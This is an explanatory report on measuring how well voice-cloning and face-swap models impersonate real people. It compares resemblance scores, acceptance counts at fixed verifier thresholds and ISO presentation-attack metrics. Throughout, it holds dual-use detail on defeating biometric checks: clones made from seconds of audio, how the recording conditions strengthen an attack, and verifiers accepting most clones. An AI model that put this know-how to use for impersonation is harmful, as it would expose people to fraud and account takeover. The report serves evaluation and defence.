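# Measuring how well generative models can impersonate people: what biometric testing offers

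## How voices and faces are cloned, compared and accepted

Voice cloning generates speech that sounds like a particular real person. Related software puts a real person's face onto somebody else in a video, or makes a still portrait talk. Film studios and audiobook publishers have legitimate uses for both. But banks, phone companies and employers also recognise people by voice and face, so a good copy may pass a check that the real person set up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), fraudsters already use AI-generated video to get past identity checks, although AI's effect on the number of attacks remains unknown.

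A developer preparing to release a generative model, or a government overseeing the release, needs a way to measure how well the model impersonates people. An obvious place to look is biometric testing, which measures how well systems recognise people by their bodies or voices. Its definitions of error are older than convincing voice clones. In this report, a clone is speech, an image or a video generated to pass as a particular real person, and the target is that person.

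### Copying a voice

Voice-cloning software needs a sample of the target's voice and the words to be spoken. In text-to-speech, the words are typed. In voice conversion, they come from a recording of another speaker, and the software replaces that speaker's voice with the target's.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public database of cloned speech, breaks text-to-speech into modules. A text encoder converts the words into features that represent pronunciation, pitch and rhythm. An acoustic decoder converts those into acoustic features, typically a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. A vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. To copy a particular voice, a separate network called a speaker encoder converts a recording of the target into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Engineers train this network so that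 embeddings of the same person's recordings are close together and those of different people's recordings are far apart. The acoustic decoder uses the embedding along with the text features, so the resulting speech is in the target's voice. Voice conversion works in much the same way, but with a sound encoder instead of a text encoder.

A generator trained on many speakers can often clone the voice of someone it has never heard without further training, which is called zero-shot cloning. Few-shot systems need an extra round of training on the target's own recordings.

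*Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward* (2025) describes how some models clone a voice by continuing a recording. During training, the model receives the opening of a recording, perhaps three seconds, along with the full text, and learns to predict the rest of the audio. A user can then supply an opening from someone who was not in the training data, plus new text, and the model continues in that person's voice. The openly released model in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, either by continuation or from an embedding. The embedding method suits real-time use, while continuation better preserves prosody, the melody and timing of the voice.

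Neither route needs much equipment. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone, with publicly released weights and training code. The model reduces a speaker to an embedding of 192 numbers. Clark and colleagues point out that a raw recording, unlike an embedding, captures the recording conditions as well as the voice.

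Recording conditions matter in test design. When Wang and colleagues built their database, they imagined three attackers. The first has about ten seconds of the target's speech, captured while the target was using the verification system. The second has about thirty seconds found online, and the third has twenty minutes gathered through a longer search. The researchers expected the ten-second sample to give a stronger attack because it would come from the same room and microphone as the recording on file. A statement that a model "clones from ten seconds" is therefore incomplete without the conditions in which those ten seconds were recorded.

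### Copying a face

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts face manipulation into four types, of which swapping and reenactment matter most for impersonation. A face swap puts the target's identity into existing footage while keeping its pose, expression, lighting and background. (Papers on face swapping instead use "target" for the footage that receives the face.) The original deepfake method trained one shared encoder and two decoders, one for each person. The encoder learned what faces have in common, such as pose and expression, and each decoder learned to draw one person. Encoding footage of the first person and passing the result through the second person's decoder produced the swap. This method required new training for every pair of people, whereas later systems such as SimSwap take an embedding of the target from a pretrained face recognition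 network and feed it to a general generator.

Reenactment keeps the target's face and animates it with someone else's movements. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) describes versions driven by another person's video and versions driven by speech alone, in which the software derives the lip movements and expressions from the audio.

A morph blends two people's portraits into one picture that resembles both. The attacker tries to get that picture onto a passport or into a database, so *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) lists morphing as an attack on enrolment. Once the morph is on file as the reference, both people can match it with their own unaltered faces.

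### From a sample to a decision

A verifier compares a sample with a claimed person's enrolled voice or face and accepts or rejects the claim. To enrol, the person supplies some speech or photographs, a network converts them into embeddings, and the verifier stores the embeddings. The speaker-recognition system in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026), for example, takes 12 to 60 seconds of speech from each person.

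Later someone turns up and claims to be that person. The verifier takes a new sample, which may be short (*ReDimNet2+* (2026) tests its verifiers on four-second windows), and passes it through the same network to get a second embedding. Then it compares the two. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between them. For an enrolled embedding *a* and a new embedding *b*,

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

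The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom divides out their lengths as vectors, so only direction affects the score. Two toy embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3), have a similarity score of 24/25, or 0.96. Identical directions give 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. The verifier accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, and rejects it otherwise. Face verifiers follow the same steps with pictures instead of speech.

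Each network spreads its scores differently, so a score of 0.6 means little until it is compared with that network's scores for known pairs, and it is not a 60% chance that the speaker is the right person. Many cloning systems use the same kind of embedding to control the voice they generate. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker network, supplies the embedding of the target's voice to several of the generators in Wang and colleagues' database. It is also the verifier that Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested against clones in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*.

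### Three kinds of trial

A trial is one comparison between a sample and an enrolled person. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of a public challenge that used the database, distinguishes three kinds of trial: genuine speech from the right person, genuine speech from another person, and a clone of the right person. The system should accept only the first.

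Conventional error rates come from the two genuine kinds. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the standard formulas for a threshold ε:

FAR(ε) = other-person trials accepted at ε / all other-person trials

FRR(ε) = right-person trials rejected at ε / all right-person trials

FAR is the false accept rate, and standards documents call the comparison-level version the false match rate. FRR is the false reject rate, or "miss rate" in the speech literature. Raising the threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR, and the equal error rate (EER) is their value at the threshold where they are equal. An operating point is the threshold at which a system is run, stated by the error rates it produces, such as "a FAR of 1%". Neither the FAR nor the FRR includes clones, which are measured separately by the attack acceptance rate, the share of clones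 that the verifier accepts as the target at a stated operating point.

Here are ten invented scores for each kind of trial.

| Trial | Scores | Accepted at 0.62 | Accepted at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person | 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71, 0.68, 0.66, 0.63, 0.59, 0.54, 0.46 | 7 | 9 |
| Other person | 0.52, 0.43, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Clone | 0.72, 0.64, 0.61, 0.58, 0.57, 0.55, 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.38 | 2 | 8 |

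At a threshold of 0.50 the verifier turns away one right person in ten and admits one stranger in ten, so the EER is 10%. It also admits eight clones. At 0.62 it admits no strangers and two clones, and the price is that three right people in ten fail to get into their own accounts. The clones have not changed. Their average score is 0.56 under both thresholds, and yet somebody could truthfully report that they succeed 20% of the time or 80% of the time. (Zero strangers out of ten is also weak evidence. A bank that wants a FAR of one in a thousand needs thousands of trials to find out whether it has one.)

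Real verifiers behave the same way. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports a test of a verifier on imitations of real speakers, each made by adjusting one of a speech generator's preset voices. The verifier was good, with an EER of 1.0% at a threshold of 0.410. It accepted 51.7% of the imitations at that threshold, and 89.1% when the threshold was relaxed to a FAR of 5%.

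The EER is a convenient summary of how well a system separates two groups, but it makes a poor operating point because hardly anyone runs a system with the two error rates equal. Wang and colleagues dropped it as the main measure for detectors in their challenge because operators have to set thresholds in advance and consider one error worse than the other. They replaced it with a function that weights each type of error by how serious it is.

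### The right person, or a real recording?

A verifier uses the cosine formula to test identity, not whether a human produced the sample. A very good clone scores high because it carries the target's voice. A detector, which the speech literature calls a countermeasure, tests whether a sample is genuine or artificial, and it needs no enrolled person for comparison. It should pass a genuine recording of anyone, including the wrong person, and flag every clone, even a bad one.

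*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), an evaluation of the Qwen3-TTS model, points out that a clone may convince a listener and still be easy for a machine to detect. The evaluation therefore includes AASIST, a public detector trained on attacks from 2019, and uses it as its makers distribute it. It reports the share of clones that the detector flags and the share of matching genuine clips that it flags by mistake. The second figure is necessary because a detector that flagged everything would catch every clone.

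Confusing the two jobs leads to misread results. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of professional voice actors, uses "detection" for cases in which a speaker-embedding system still recognises the actor in a clone. A high detection rate in that study means that the clones resemble their targets, whereas in a paper about clone detectors it would mean that the clones had been identified as fake.

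Some services run both a verifier and a detector, or a single system trained to do both jobs, and accept only genuine speech from the right person. For these services, an attack acceptance rate measured on a verifier alone may overstate how often a clone would be accepted, by an amount that depends on the detector.

### When the generator is the thing under test

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to inform decisions about training and release. They use "capability evaluation" to mean a test of what a model could do if someone wanted to misuse it. Separate tests measure whether the model is inclined to cause harm by itself. A worrying result might lead a developer to delay training, withhold the model or release it with tighter restrictions.

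They were concerned with disasters on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cloned voice on one phone call does far less harm, so calling a test of impersonation a dangerous-capability evaluation stretches the term a little. The same logic still applies, because such an evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful well enough to affect decisions about its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators before release. It calls a result a false negative when the test misses a capability and a false positive when the test exaggerates one.

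Biometric tests were designed to evaluate verifiers, and the attacks are normally test material. The standard ISO measure for a complete system, IAPAR, is the share of attacks of one type that the system accepts, and a vendor wants it low. An evaluator of generative models instead keeps the verifier and its threshold fixed and varies the generator.

Hong and colleagues' experiment can be read as a test of either the verifier or the voice generators. They used genuine speech to set the verifier's threshold at a strict false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.01%. Then they cloned 50 Mandarin speakers with three openly available generators, each trained on twenty minutes of speech per person. The verifier accepted 82.7% of the clones from Bert-VITS2, 56.2% from GPT-SoVITS and 43.1% from RVC. This is a bad failure for the verifier. It also makes Bert-VITS2 the most dangerous of the three generators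 against this verifier at this setting, though the ranking might differ with another verifier.

When a verifier is used to measure a generator, the verifier's faults distort the result. A verifier that rejects nearly everybody makes any generator look harmless, while one that accepts nearly everybody makes even a crude generator look alarming. An acceptance rate should therefore be reported with the verifier's FAR and FRR. It also helps to include a control group of artificial voices that do not imitate the target. In the preset-voice experiment, the verifier accepted only 1.4% of the unadjusted presets at its EER threshold, close to its 1.0% rate for human strangers. A general tendency to accept synthetic speech can therefore explain very little of why half of the adjusted voices were accepted, and the main cause was their imitation of the target.

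Evaluators have five main ways of measuring how well a model impersonates people:

- They can score resemblance, reporting how similar the clones are to the target on average, as Clark and colleagues do with a cosine multiplied by 100.
- They can fix a verifier's operating point in advance and count the share of clones that it accepts.
- They can weigh each type of error by what it costs and how often it is likely to occur, and combine the results into one figure.
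- They can play or show the clones to people and record how many are deceived.
- They can test the product as released, with its consent checks and filters switched on, to find out what a user could actually get from it.

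## The case for scoring resemblance

Researchers who build speech and face generators usually test them by measuring how closely the output resembles the target. For speech, they pass each clone and a real recording of the target through a speaker encoder, take the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and average the results over a test set. Papers call this average SIM or SECS. Zheng and Maleki (2025), in *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, describe it as one of two standard automatic measures of cloned speech. The other is the word error rate, which compares a software transcript of the clone with the text the model was supposed to speak. A clone has to do well on both, because garbled speech is a poor impersonation even when the voice matches.

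### Calculating the score

Write f(x) for the encoder's embedding of a recording x. If a model produces N clones g₁ … g_N, and rᵢ is the reference clip for clone gᵢ, then

SIM = (1/N) Σ cos(f(gᵢ), f(rᵢ))

A verifier computes the same cosine, but here nobody applies a threshold to it.

For voices, the common encoders are WavLM, ECAPA-TDNN and Resemblyzer. WavLM is a large network that learned from unlabelled speech, and researchers use versions of it tuned to tell speakers apart. *ClonEval* (2025), an open voice-cloning benchmark, ranks models on its public leaderboard by their average WavLM score. For faces, the usual choice is ArcFace, a face recognition network. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, use it to compare image generators on about 300 people. (They work for Phota Labs, whose own product comes out on top.)

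Encoders produce very different scores for the same clones. In *CaDiS* (2026), a paper on streaming speech generation, one voice-conversion system scores 0.868 with Resemblyzer, 0.675 with WeSpeaker and 0.439 with WavLM. The same encoder's score for real recordings is a useful baseline. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), real English speech scores 0.734 with WavLM, and the model's clones score 0.762. A clone can outscore the real person because it copies the clip it is compared with, whereas the person's other recordings vary naturally. Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026) treat the real score as a ceiling in *MYSTIQUE*, a paper on face replacement for film. A real photo of the target scores 0.677 on their test, and they do not rank any method that scores higher.

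### One clip or several

A single clip reflects the speaker's mood and the microphone as well as the voice. To reduce their influence, a researcher can average the embeddings of several clips and compare the clone with that average, called a centroid. Ren and colleagues do this for faces, using all of a person's enrolment photos.

Another option is to compare the clone with each reference separately and average the scores, as *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) does with four photos per person. This gives a lower number. If every embedding has length 1 and m is the average of the reference embeddings, then

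score against the centroid = average of the separate scores / ‖m‖

The average of several different unit vectors is shorter than 1, so dividing by its length raises any positive score. If four clips each have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, their average has a length of 0.88, and the same clone scores 0.70 by the separate method but 0.80 against the centroid.

It also matters whether the references include the sample that the generator received. Cheng and colleagues give each generator 24 photos of the target and score the result against 24 others. *AnyPhoto* (2026) reports similarity to the supplied photo and to a different photo of the same person, and uses the two to calculate how far a model merely copies the supplied photo. The unseen reference is the better test of impersonation, because an attacker will rarely have the exact recording or photo that a bank has on file.

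### Asking people

Listener ratings are the human counterpart of the cosine. In the usual test, people hear a real clip and a clone and rate how similar the voices are from 1 to 5. The average rating is the similarity mean opinion score (S-MOS). In *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked twenty native speakers per language to judge the voice regardless of the words or the recording quality.

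Tests that share this name differ in their details. *MimicLM* (2026) used ten trained listeners, who rated accent separately from similarity. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) counts accent and speaking style as part of similarity. Its S-MOS of 4.74 for VoxCPM2 is therefore not comparable with the 4.11 in English that Guan and colleagues report for their own model, VoxMel. Some tests also use other scales. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) had 16 people rate clones from several models side by side from 0 to 100. *SSL-GMMVC* (2026) used a four-point scale and included a hidden pair of real recordings of the same speaker. The researchers excluded anyone who gave that pair the lowest mark, since those listeners were presumably not paying attention.

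With faces, researchers often ask raters for a choice instead of a rating. Cheng and colleagues showed people three photos of the target and two generated results, and asked which result looked more like the target. Agreement between raters was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ren and colleagues recruited only the people depicted and others who knew them, reasoning that strangers can miss what makes a face recognisable. But their raters also considered image quality and whether the picture followed the instructions, so the study did not measure likeness alone.

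### A benchmark with three encoders

*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, August 2026) applies the automatic method with some care. The researchers had taught a video-and-sound generator to clone voices and wanted to compare it with specialised speech models. They built a benchmark of 674 samples from 30 native English speakers and used a different sentence for each sample, so that shared wording could not inflate the similarity scores. Before scoring, they trimmed silences, equalised the volume and converted all the audio to the same sampling rate.

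The researchers scored each clone with three encoders, first against the clip the model had received and then against the centroid of that clip and three others from the same speaker. Each cell below lists the one-clip score, then the centroid score. K6A_5B is their main model, and K6AV_LITE is a smaller, faster version.

| Model | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM | Resemblyzer | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
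| K6A_5B | 0.766 / 0.770 | 0.944 / 0.951 | 0.866 / 0.878 | 5.76% |
| Qwen3-TTS 0.6B | 0.678 / 0.711 | 0.936 / 0.946 | 0.840 / 0.864 | 0.81% |
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B | 0.674 / 0.709 | 0.938 / 0.951 | 0.839 / 0.864 | 0.74% |
| IndexTTS2 | 0.695 / 0.693 | 0.885 / 0.878 | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.96% |
| XTTS-v2 | 0.575 / 0.611 | 0.923 / 0.940 | 0.816 / 0.841 | 1.14% |
| K6AV_LITE | 0.640 / 0.630 | 0.847 / 0.846 | 0.826 / 0.843 | 5.08% |
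| NAVA | 0.624 / 0.625 | 0.852 / 0.850 | 0.759 / 0.780 | 5.82% |

K6A_5B has the highest score on every measure except the WavLM centroid, where it ties with the larger Qwen3-TTS model. Its lead is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one encoder, because it scores at or near the top on three that were built separately. In a paired test, which compares two models' scores sample by sample, the probability of such differences arising by chance was below 10⁻⁸⁹. That figure is too low, because samples from the same 30 speakers are not fully independent, but K6A_5B's average lead is still clear.

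Averaged over the encoders, K6A_5B leads its best rival by 0.041 against one clip but by only 0.025 against the centroid. Mikheev and colleagues say their model reproduces the acoustic quirks of the reference clip, while the Qwen3-TTS models and IndexTTS2 produce a cleaner, studio-like voice. Those quirks count for less against the centroid, which averages four clips, so part of the one-clip lead probably comes from copying the recording rather than the speaker. The centroid still includes the supplied clip, so a centroid of unseen clips might narrow the lead further.

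### Why developers rely on it

A similarity score takes almost no effort to compute once the clones exist. Mikheev and colleagues ran 82 further tests to find which settings affect cloning, and few teams could repeat a listening test that many times. Similarity rose with the length of the reference clip up to about four seconds and then levelled off. Generating speech in a different language from the reference lowered similarity by about 0.05.

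Developers also use the score during training, where human ratings would be far too slow. Guan and colleagues had VoxMel produce eight versions of each sentence and rewarded it for those that matched the target's voice and were transcribed correctly. After 1,000 updates, its similarity score in English rose from 0.738 to 0.753. A model trained this way may learn the peculiarities of one encoder, so the final test should use another. Cheng and colleagues, for example, scored their results with ArcFace, which they did not use in their training losses.

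Because the score is continuous, it can register changes too small for a listening test to detect. Zheng and Maleki changed how strongly the F5-TTS model follows the reference voice, and its score on one test set rose from 0.675 to 0.682. *Guidance at Pure Noise Erodes Speaker Similarity in Few-Step Token-Conditioned Flow-Matching TTS* (2026) compares similar adjustments, and all but one of the differences from the standard method in its main results are statistically significant. By contrast, the five systems in Guan and colleagues' Chinese listening test received S-MOS values between 3.89 and 4.01, each with a margin of error of about 0.1, so the test could not reliably rank them.

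Counting acceptances also loses detail, because a clone that barely passes counts the same as one that passes easily. Suppose that clone scores follow a bell curve and that a better model shifts the whole curve up slightly. If half the clones already pass, detecting the shift by counting takes about 1.6 times as many clones as detecting it from the average score. If 99% already pass, it takes about 14 times as many. Once every clone passes, only the average can still rise. Similarly, a strict verifier might reject every clone from three successive models while their similarity rose steadily, and an evaluator who looked only at acceptances would have no warning that clones from the fourth might pass.

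An acceptance rate also depends on the chosen threshold. Ren and colleagues avoid choosing one by plotting the share of images that would pass at every threshold in a range. The generators' pass rates are similar at lenient thresholds but diverge at strict ones. The average score summarises the whole curve, because it equals the area under the curve between 0 and 1 if no score is negative. The average gives equal weight to all thresholds, including those no bank would use, which is reasonable for comparing generators but a poor way to predict results at a particular bank.

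### Choosing an encoder that agrees with listeners

Researchers commonly pick the encoder with the lowest equal error rate (EER), assuming that a network that is better at telling people apart is also better at measuring how alike they sound. Chen, Dong and colleagues (September 2026) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* and found no support for it.

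They used a public set of recordings for which 13 listeners had rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 6. For each encoder, they calculated the rank correlation between its cosine scores and the listeners' average ratings, and called this perceptual alignment. They kept only the 16,905 pairs of different people. If they had included same-person pairs, a system that could only detect whether two recordings came from the same person would have reached a correlation of 0.715.

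The researchers trained five types of network with seven training objectives each. Across the 35 combinations, the correlation between EER and perceptual alignment was just 0.07. Two versions of ECAPA-TDNN had the same EER, 1.47%, but alignments of 0.11 and 0.41. The less aligned version was trained to sort recordings into a fixed list of speakers, and the other to match each recording to the average of the same speaker's other recordings.

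Chen and colleagues trace the difference to how many directions an encoder uses to spread speakers apart. They average each speaker's embeddings, find the main directions in which those averages vary, and measure the variance λ along each one. The effective dimensionality is

d_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Effective dimensionality is 2 when two directions have equal variance. When the variances are 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. It had a correlation of −0.95 with perceptual alignment, so encoders that used fewer directions agreed better with listeners. The researchers connect this to earlier evidence that people judge voices along only a few dimensions. An encoder trained to tell thousands of speakers apart has to find differences between similar voices that a listener would barely notice.

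They then reduced the dimensionality by shortening the embedding. Cutting one version of ECAPA-TDNN from 192 numbers to three raised its alignment from 0.08 to 0.74. It also raised the EER from 1.6% to 20.5%, which is too high for a usable verifier but close to the 17.7% error rate of human listeners on the same collection of recordings. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlation is. But low dimensionality is not sufficient by itself, since another version became unstable at three numbers and its alignment averaged only 0.29.

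Two more studies found that encoders differ in how well they match human judgement. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 speech and audio models with listener ratings and found partial agreement that varied widely between models. In *VIPBench* (2026), which includes 800 pairs containing a clone, the ranking of encoders trained on speaker labels changes depending on whether they are scored against who was really speaking or who listeners thought was speaking.

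Chen and colleagues propose effective dimensionality as a way to choose an encoder, not to score clones. Their listeners compared real recordings of different people, so the result may not carry over to a clone and its target, which are much more alike. Still, it strengthens the case for measuring resemblance separately from acceptance, since an excellent verifier can be a poor guide to how alike two voices sound. It also casts doubt on current practice, because four public encoders tested in the study had low EERs but aligned poorly with listeners.

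### What developers claim for the score

Papers that score resemblance usually claim only that, according to a given encoder, one model's clones are closer to the target than another's. Zheng and Maleki treat SIM as a measure of how well a model follows the reference audio. Xiang and colleagues tested cloning from noisy and echoing recordings without clean recordings of the same speech for comparison, and they called similarity "an auxiliary measure" rather than an absolute estimate.

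Developers are also fairly open that the score can differ from what people perceive. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* warns that SIM does not always reflect how good a clone sounds, because listeners are more sensitive to personal details and consistency of style. Cheng and colleagues report human choices alongside a face recognition score because the score reflects whether two photos show the same person rather than how closely the faces resemble each other.

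A similarity score is not a prediction that a clone will get past a verifier or deceive a person. Guan and colleagues warn that VoxMel could be used for impersonation and attacks on speaker verification, but they do not present its similarity score of 0.753 as a measure of either danger.

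## The case for counting acceptances at a fixed operating point

Testers of biometric systems usually count successful attacks instead of averaging scores. An attack succeeds if a system running at a declared setting accepts it as the target, and a near miss counts as a failure. An average can hide how often attacks succeed. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, the clones had an average similarity to their targets of more than 0.55, a little below the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of one speaker. The verifier accepted 82.7% of the clones from the most successful generator, although someone who saw only the similarity figures might have expected most clones to fail.

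The main standard for this kind of test is ISO/IEC 30107-3, part 3 of *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). (The Czech national edition, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), has the same English text.) The standard covers presentation attacks, in which someone puts a fake in front of a camera, microphone or other sensor to interfere with the system. The fake might be a printed photo, a silicone mask or a recording played through a loudspeaker.

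### The four main error rates

Two of the standard's rates describe a detector by itself. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector passes as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the detector flags presentation i and 0 if it passes it. For N attacks of one type and M genuine presentations,

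APCER = 1 − (1/N) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the attacks

BPCER = (1/M) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the genuine presentations

The other two describe a full system, which includes a verifier. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the attack acceptance rate of the whole system, and the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) adds the false reject rate (FRR) at the same threshold τ:

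IAPAR(τ) = attacks of one type that the system accepts as the target / all attacks of that type

RIAPAR(τ) = IAPAR(τ) + FRR(τ)

The standard's definition of RIAPAR mistakenly expands IAPAR as an "identification rate". The formula above comes from slides by Busch, who leads a working group on the ISO committee responsible for the standard.

IAPAR is easy to confuse with the false accept rate (FAR), which counts only impostors who claim to be someone else but present their own face or voice. Idiap, a Swiss institute that tests biometric products, calls these "zero-effort" impostors.

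RIAPAR, new in the 2023 edition, adds the rate at which a system rejects the right person to the rate at which it accepts attacks. This makes it harder for a vendor to look secure by rejecting nearly everybody. In one of the standard's illustrations, a system with a badly chosen threshold accepts no attacks but rejects the right person 65% of the time, for a RIAPAR of 65%. With a more usable threshold, it rejects the right person 1% of the time and accepts 41% of attacks, for a RIAPAR of 42%. In another illustration, the two rates are better balanced at 3% and 4%, for a RIAPAR of 7%.

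The sum is crude because it treats a percentage point of rejected customers as exactly as bad as a percentage point of accepted attacks. The system that lets in 41% of attacks therefore comes out ahead of the one that lets in none. The sum also fits awkwardly with another of the standard's rules, which forbids testers to combine APCER and BPCER into one figure. *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019) averages the two, so a detector that passes 20% of attacks and flags no customers gets the same score as one that passes no attacks and flags 20% of customers. RIAPAR has the same defect, but a report that follows the standard must also give the IAPAR and the FRR, so readers can see what went into the sum.

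### A test with 10,000 genuine presentations and 1,000 attacks

ID R&D, which sells software for detecting fakes, has published an example showing how the four rates fit together. The test consists of 10,000 genuine presentations by enrolled people and 1,000 attacks, each aimed at a particular target. Everything goes to the detector first, and whatever passes goes to the verifier.

| | Genuine presentations | Attacks |
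|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after the detector | 9,580 | 4 |
| Left after the verifier | 9,575 | 3 |

The detector flags 420 genuine presentations, so the BPCER is 4.2%. It passes four attacks, so the APCER is 0.4%. The rates for the full system are

IAPAR = 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

FRR = (420 + 5) / 10,000 = 4.25%

RIAPAR = 0.3% + 4.25% = 4.55%

The detector removed 420 samples before they reached the verifier, so the verifier's rejection rate is 5/9,580, or 0.052%. Adding that rate to the BPCER would give a slightly wrong FRR, so adding the counts is safer.

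In this example, the detector stops 996 attacks and the verifier stops one, but the detector also causes 99% of the false rejections. ID R&D uses the example to argue that buyers should look for a low BPCER, which is a selling point of its own product, though the arithmetic is the same for any product.

### Why an attack must pass both the detector and the verifier

The standard lists three properties a fake needs to pass for a particular person. It must pass as natural with the detector, pass as natural with any quality checks, and have features that match the target's stored reference. Testing the detector alone covers only the first property and testing the verifier alone covers only the third, while testing the full system covers all three.

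An evaluator cannot work out the full-system result from separate tests of the parts. Suppose a verifier alone would accept 800 of 1,000 clones and a detector alone would pass 100. If the two results are unrelated, about 80 clones will get through both. But heavy processing may have removed both the traces of synthesis and much of the target's voice from the clones that escape detection, in which case very few will match. Or the clones that escape detection may also be the best matches for the target's voice, and all 100 may get through. The separate rates are compatible with any IAPAR from 0% to 10%, so the evaluator has to send the same clones through both parts and count the ones that pass both.

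A drawback of full-system tests is that a rejection may come without a reason. In the standard's example, an iris scanner fails to capture an image from a fake eye, and the tester can't tell whether the detector or a quality check was responsible. This matters a good deal when testing a generator, because a clone might fail for being too quiet or because the video has an unexpected resolution, and neither failure means that the generator is bad at impersonation. It therefore helps to record each component's decision as well as the final result. Under the standard, testers who can see the detector's decisions should already be reporting them separately.

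The standard also allows testers to run a detector and a verifier offline on a stored collection of samples, which is close to how researchers usually test generators. But many detectors use extra sensors, and stored recordings and images don't include those sensors' readings, so ISO/IEC warns that a collection made for one system may not suit another.

### Separate results for each type of attack

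ID R&D's example pools all 1,000 attacks. Under 30107-3 that would be acceptable only if they were all of one type, because the standard defines APCER and IAPAR for a single "species" of fake. A species is a set of fakes made by the same method but based on different people. Suppose the attacks were 100 each of ten types, and all four that fooled the detector were silicone masks. The masks would have an APCER of 4% and an IAPAR of 3%, ten times the pooled figures, and the other nine types would have rates of zero.

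In a starker example from the standard, also with ten types of attack, one system detects 90% of attacks overall because it catches every example of nine types and misses every example of the tenth. Another detects 85% of each type. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. It would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using that type.

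A tester who wants a single figure for a detector should therefore report the worst type rather than the average:

APCER at attack potential AP = the highest APCER among types with attack potential no greater than AP

Attack potential measures how much skill, knowledge and money an attack takes. The reported figure is based on the assumption that attackers will use the best method within their means. According to the standard, attackers who choose a method at random, or choose whatever is easiest to make, will do less well than the figure suggests.

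The worst result usually overstates the true success rate, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. If ten types all have a true success rate of 5% and a tester tries each one 100 times, the worst will typically show a rate of 8% or 9%. The standard describes an optional two-phase test that can deal with this. The tester first tries all the types, then tests the successful ones much more thoroughly. A rate calculated from the second phase alone does not have this bias.

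With generative models, it is less obvious what counts as a type. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European specification for a different kind of attack, gives the example of a set of face deepfakes made with the same software. By that definition, Hong and colleagues tested three types of clone. The average acceptance rate is 60.7%, but none of the three types has that rate. A bank that uses the verifier should worry about the highest rate, while someone comparing generators needs all three. Even results for a single generator may need to be reported separately, since a clone made from three seconds of speech takes a different amount of effort from one made from twenty minutes and may succeed at a different rate.

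### Choosing the threshold before testing the clones

Evaluators who chose a threshold after looking at the clones' scores could get almost any acceptance rate they liked. To prevent this, they can fix the threshold using genuine data alone:

1. Compare genuine samples from different people and sort the scores from highest to lowest. With 100,000 comparisons, setting the threshold at the hundredth-highest score gives a FAR of 0.1%.
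2. Compare genuine samples from the same person and record how many score below that threshold. This gives the verifier's FRR.
3. If the system has a detector, set its threshold in a similar way, for example so that it flags 1% of genuine samples. The full system's FRR then includes these people as well as those the verifier rejects.
4. Leave both thresholds alone, run the clones and count how many get through.

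The first two steps need a lot of data. For genuine presentations, the standard refers testers to the Rule of 30, under which at least 30 errors are needed to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Measuring a FAR of 0.1% therefore takes about 30,000 independent comparisons, and a FAR of 0.01% takes about 300,000. In ID R&D's example, the FRR is based on 425 errors, well above the 30 needed, but the verifier's own rejection rate is based on only five. The standard is less strict about the number of attacks, because a tester can show that a particular attack works repeatedly without making thousands of attempts.

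In the verification experiments of *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), a study of phone-based identity checks, the researchers used training data to choose a threshold at which they expected an FRR of 1%. They point out that a method with a low equal error rate (EER) may still accept many impostors at that threshold.

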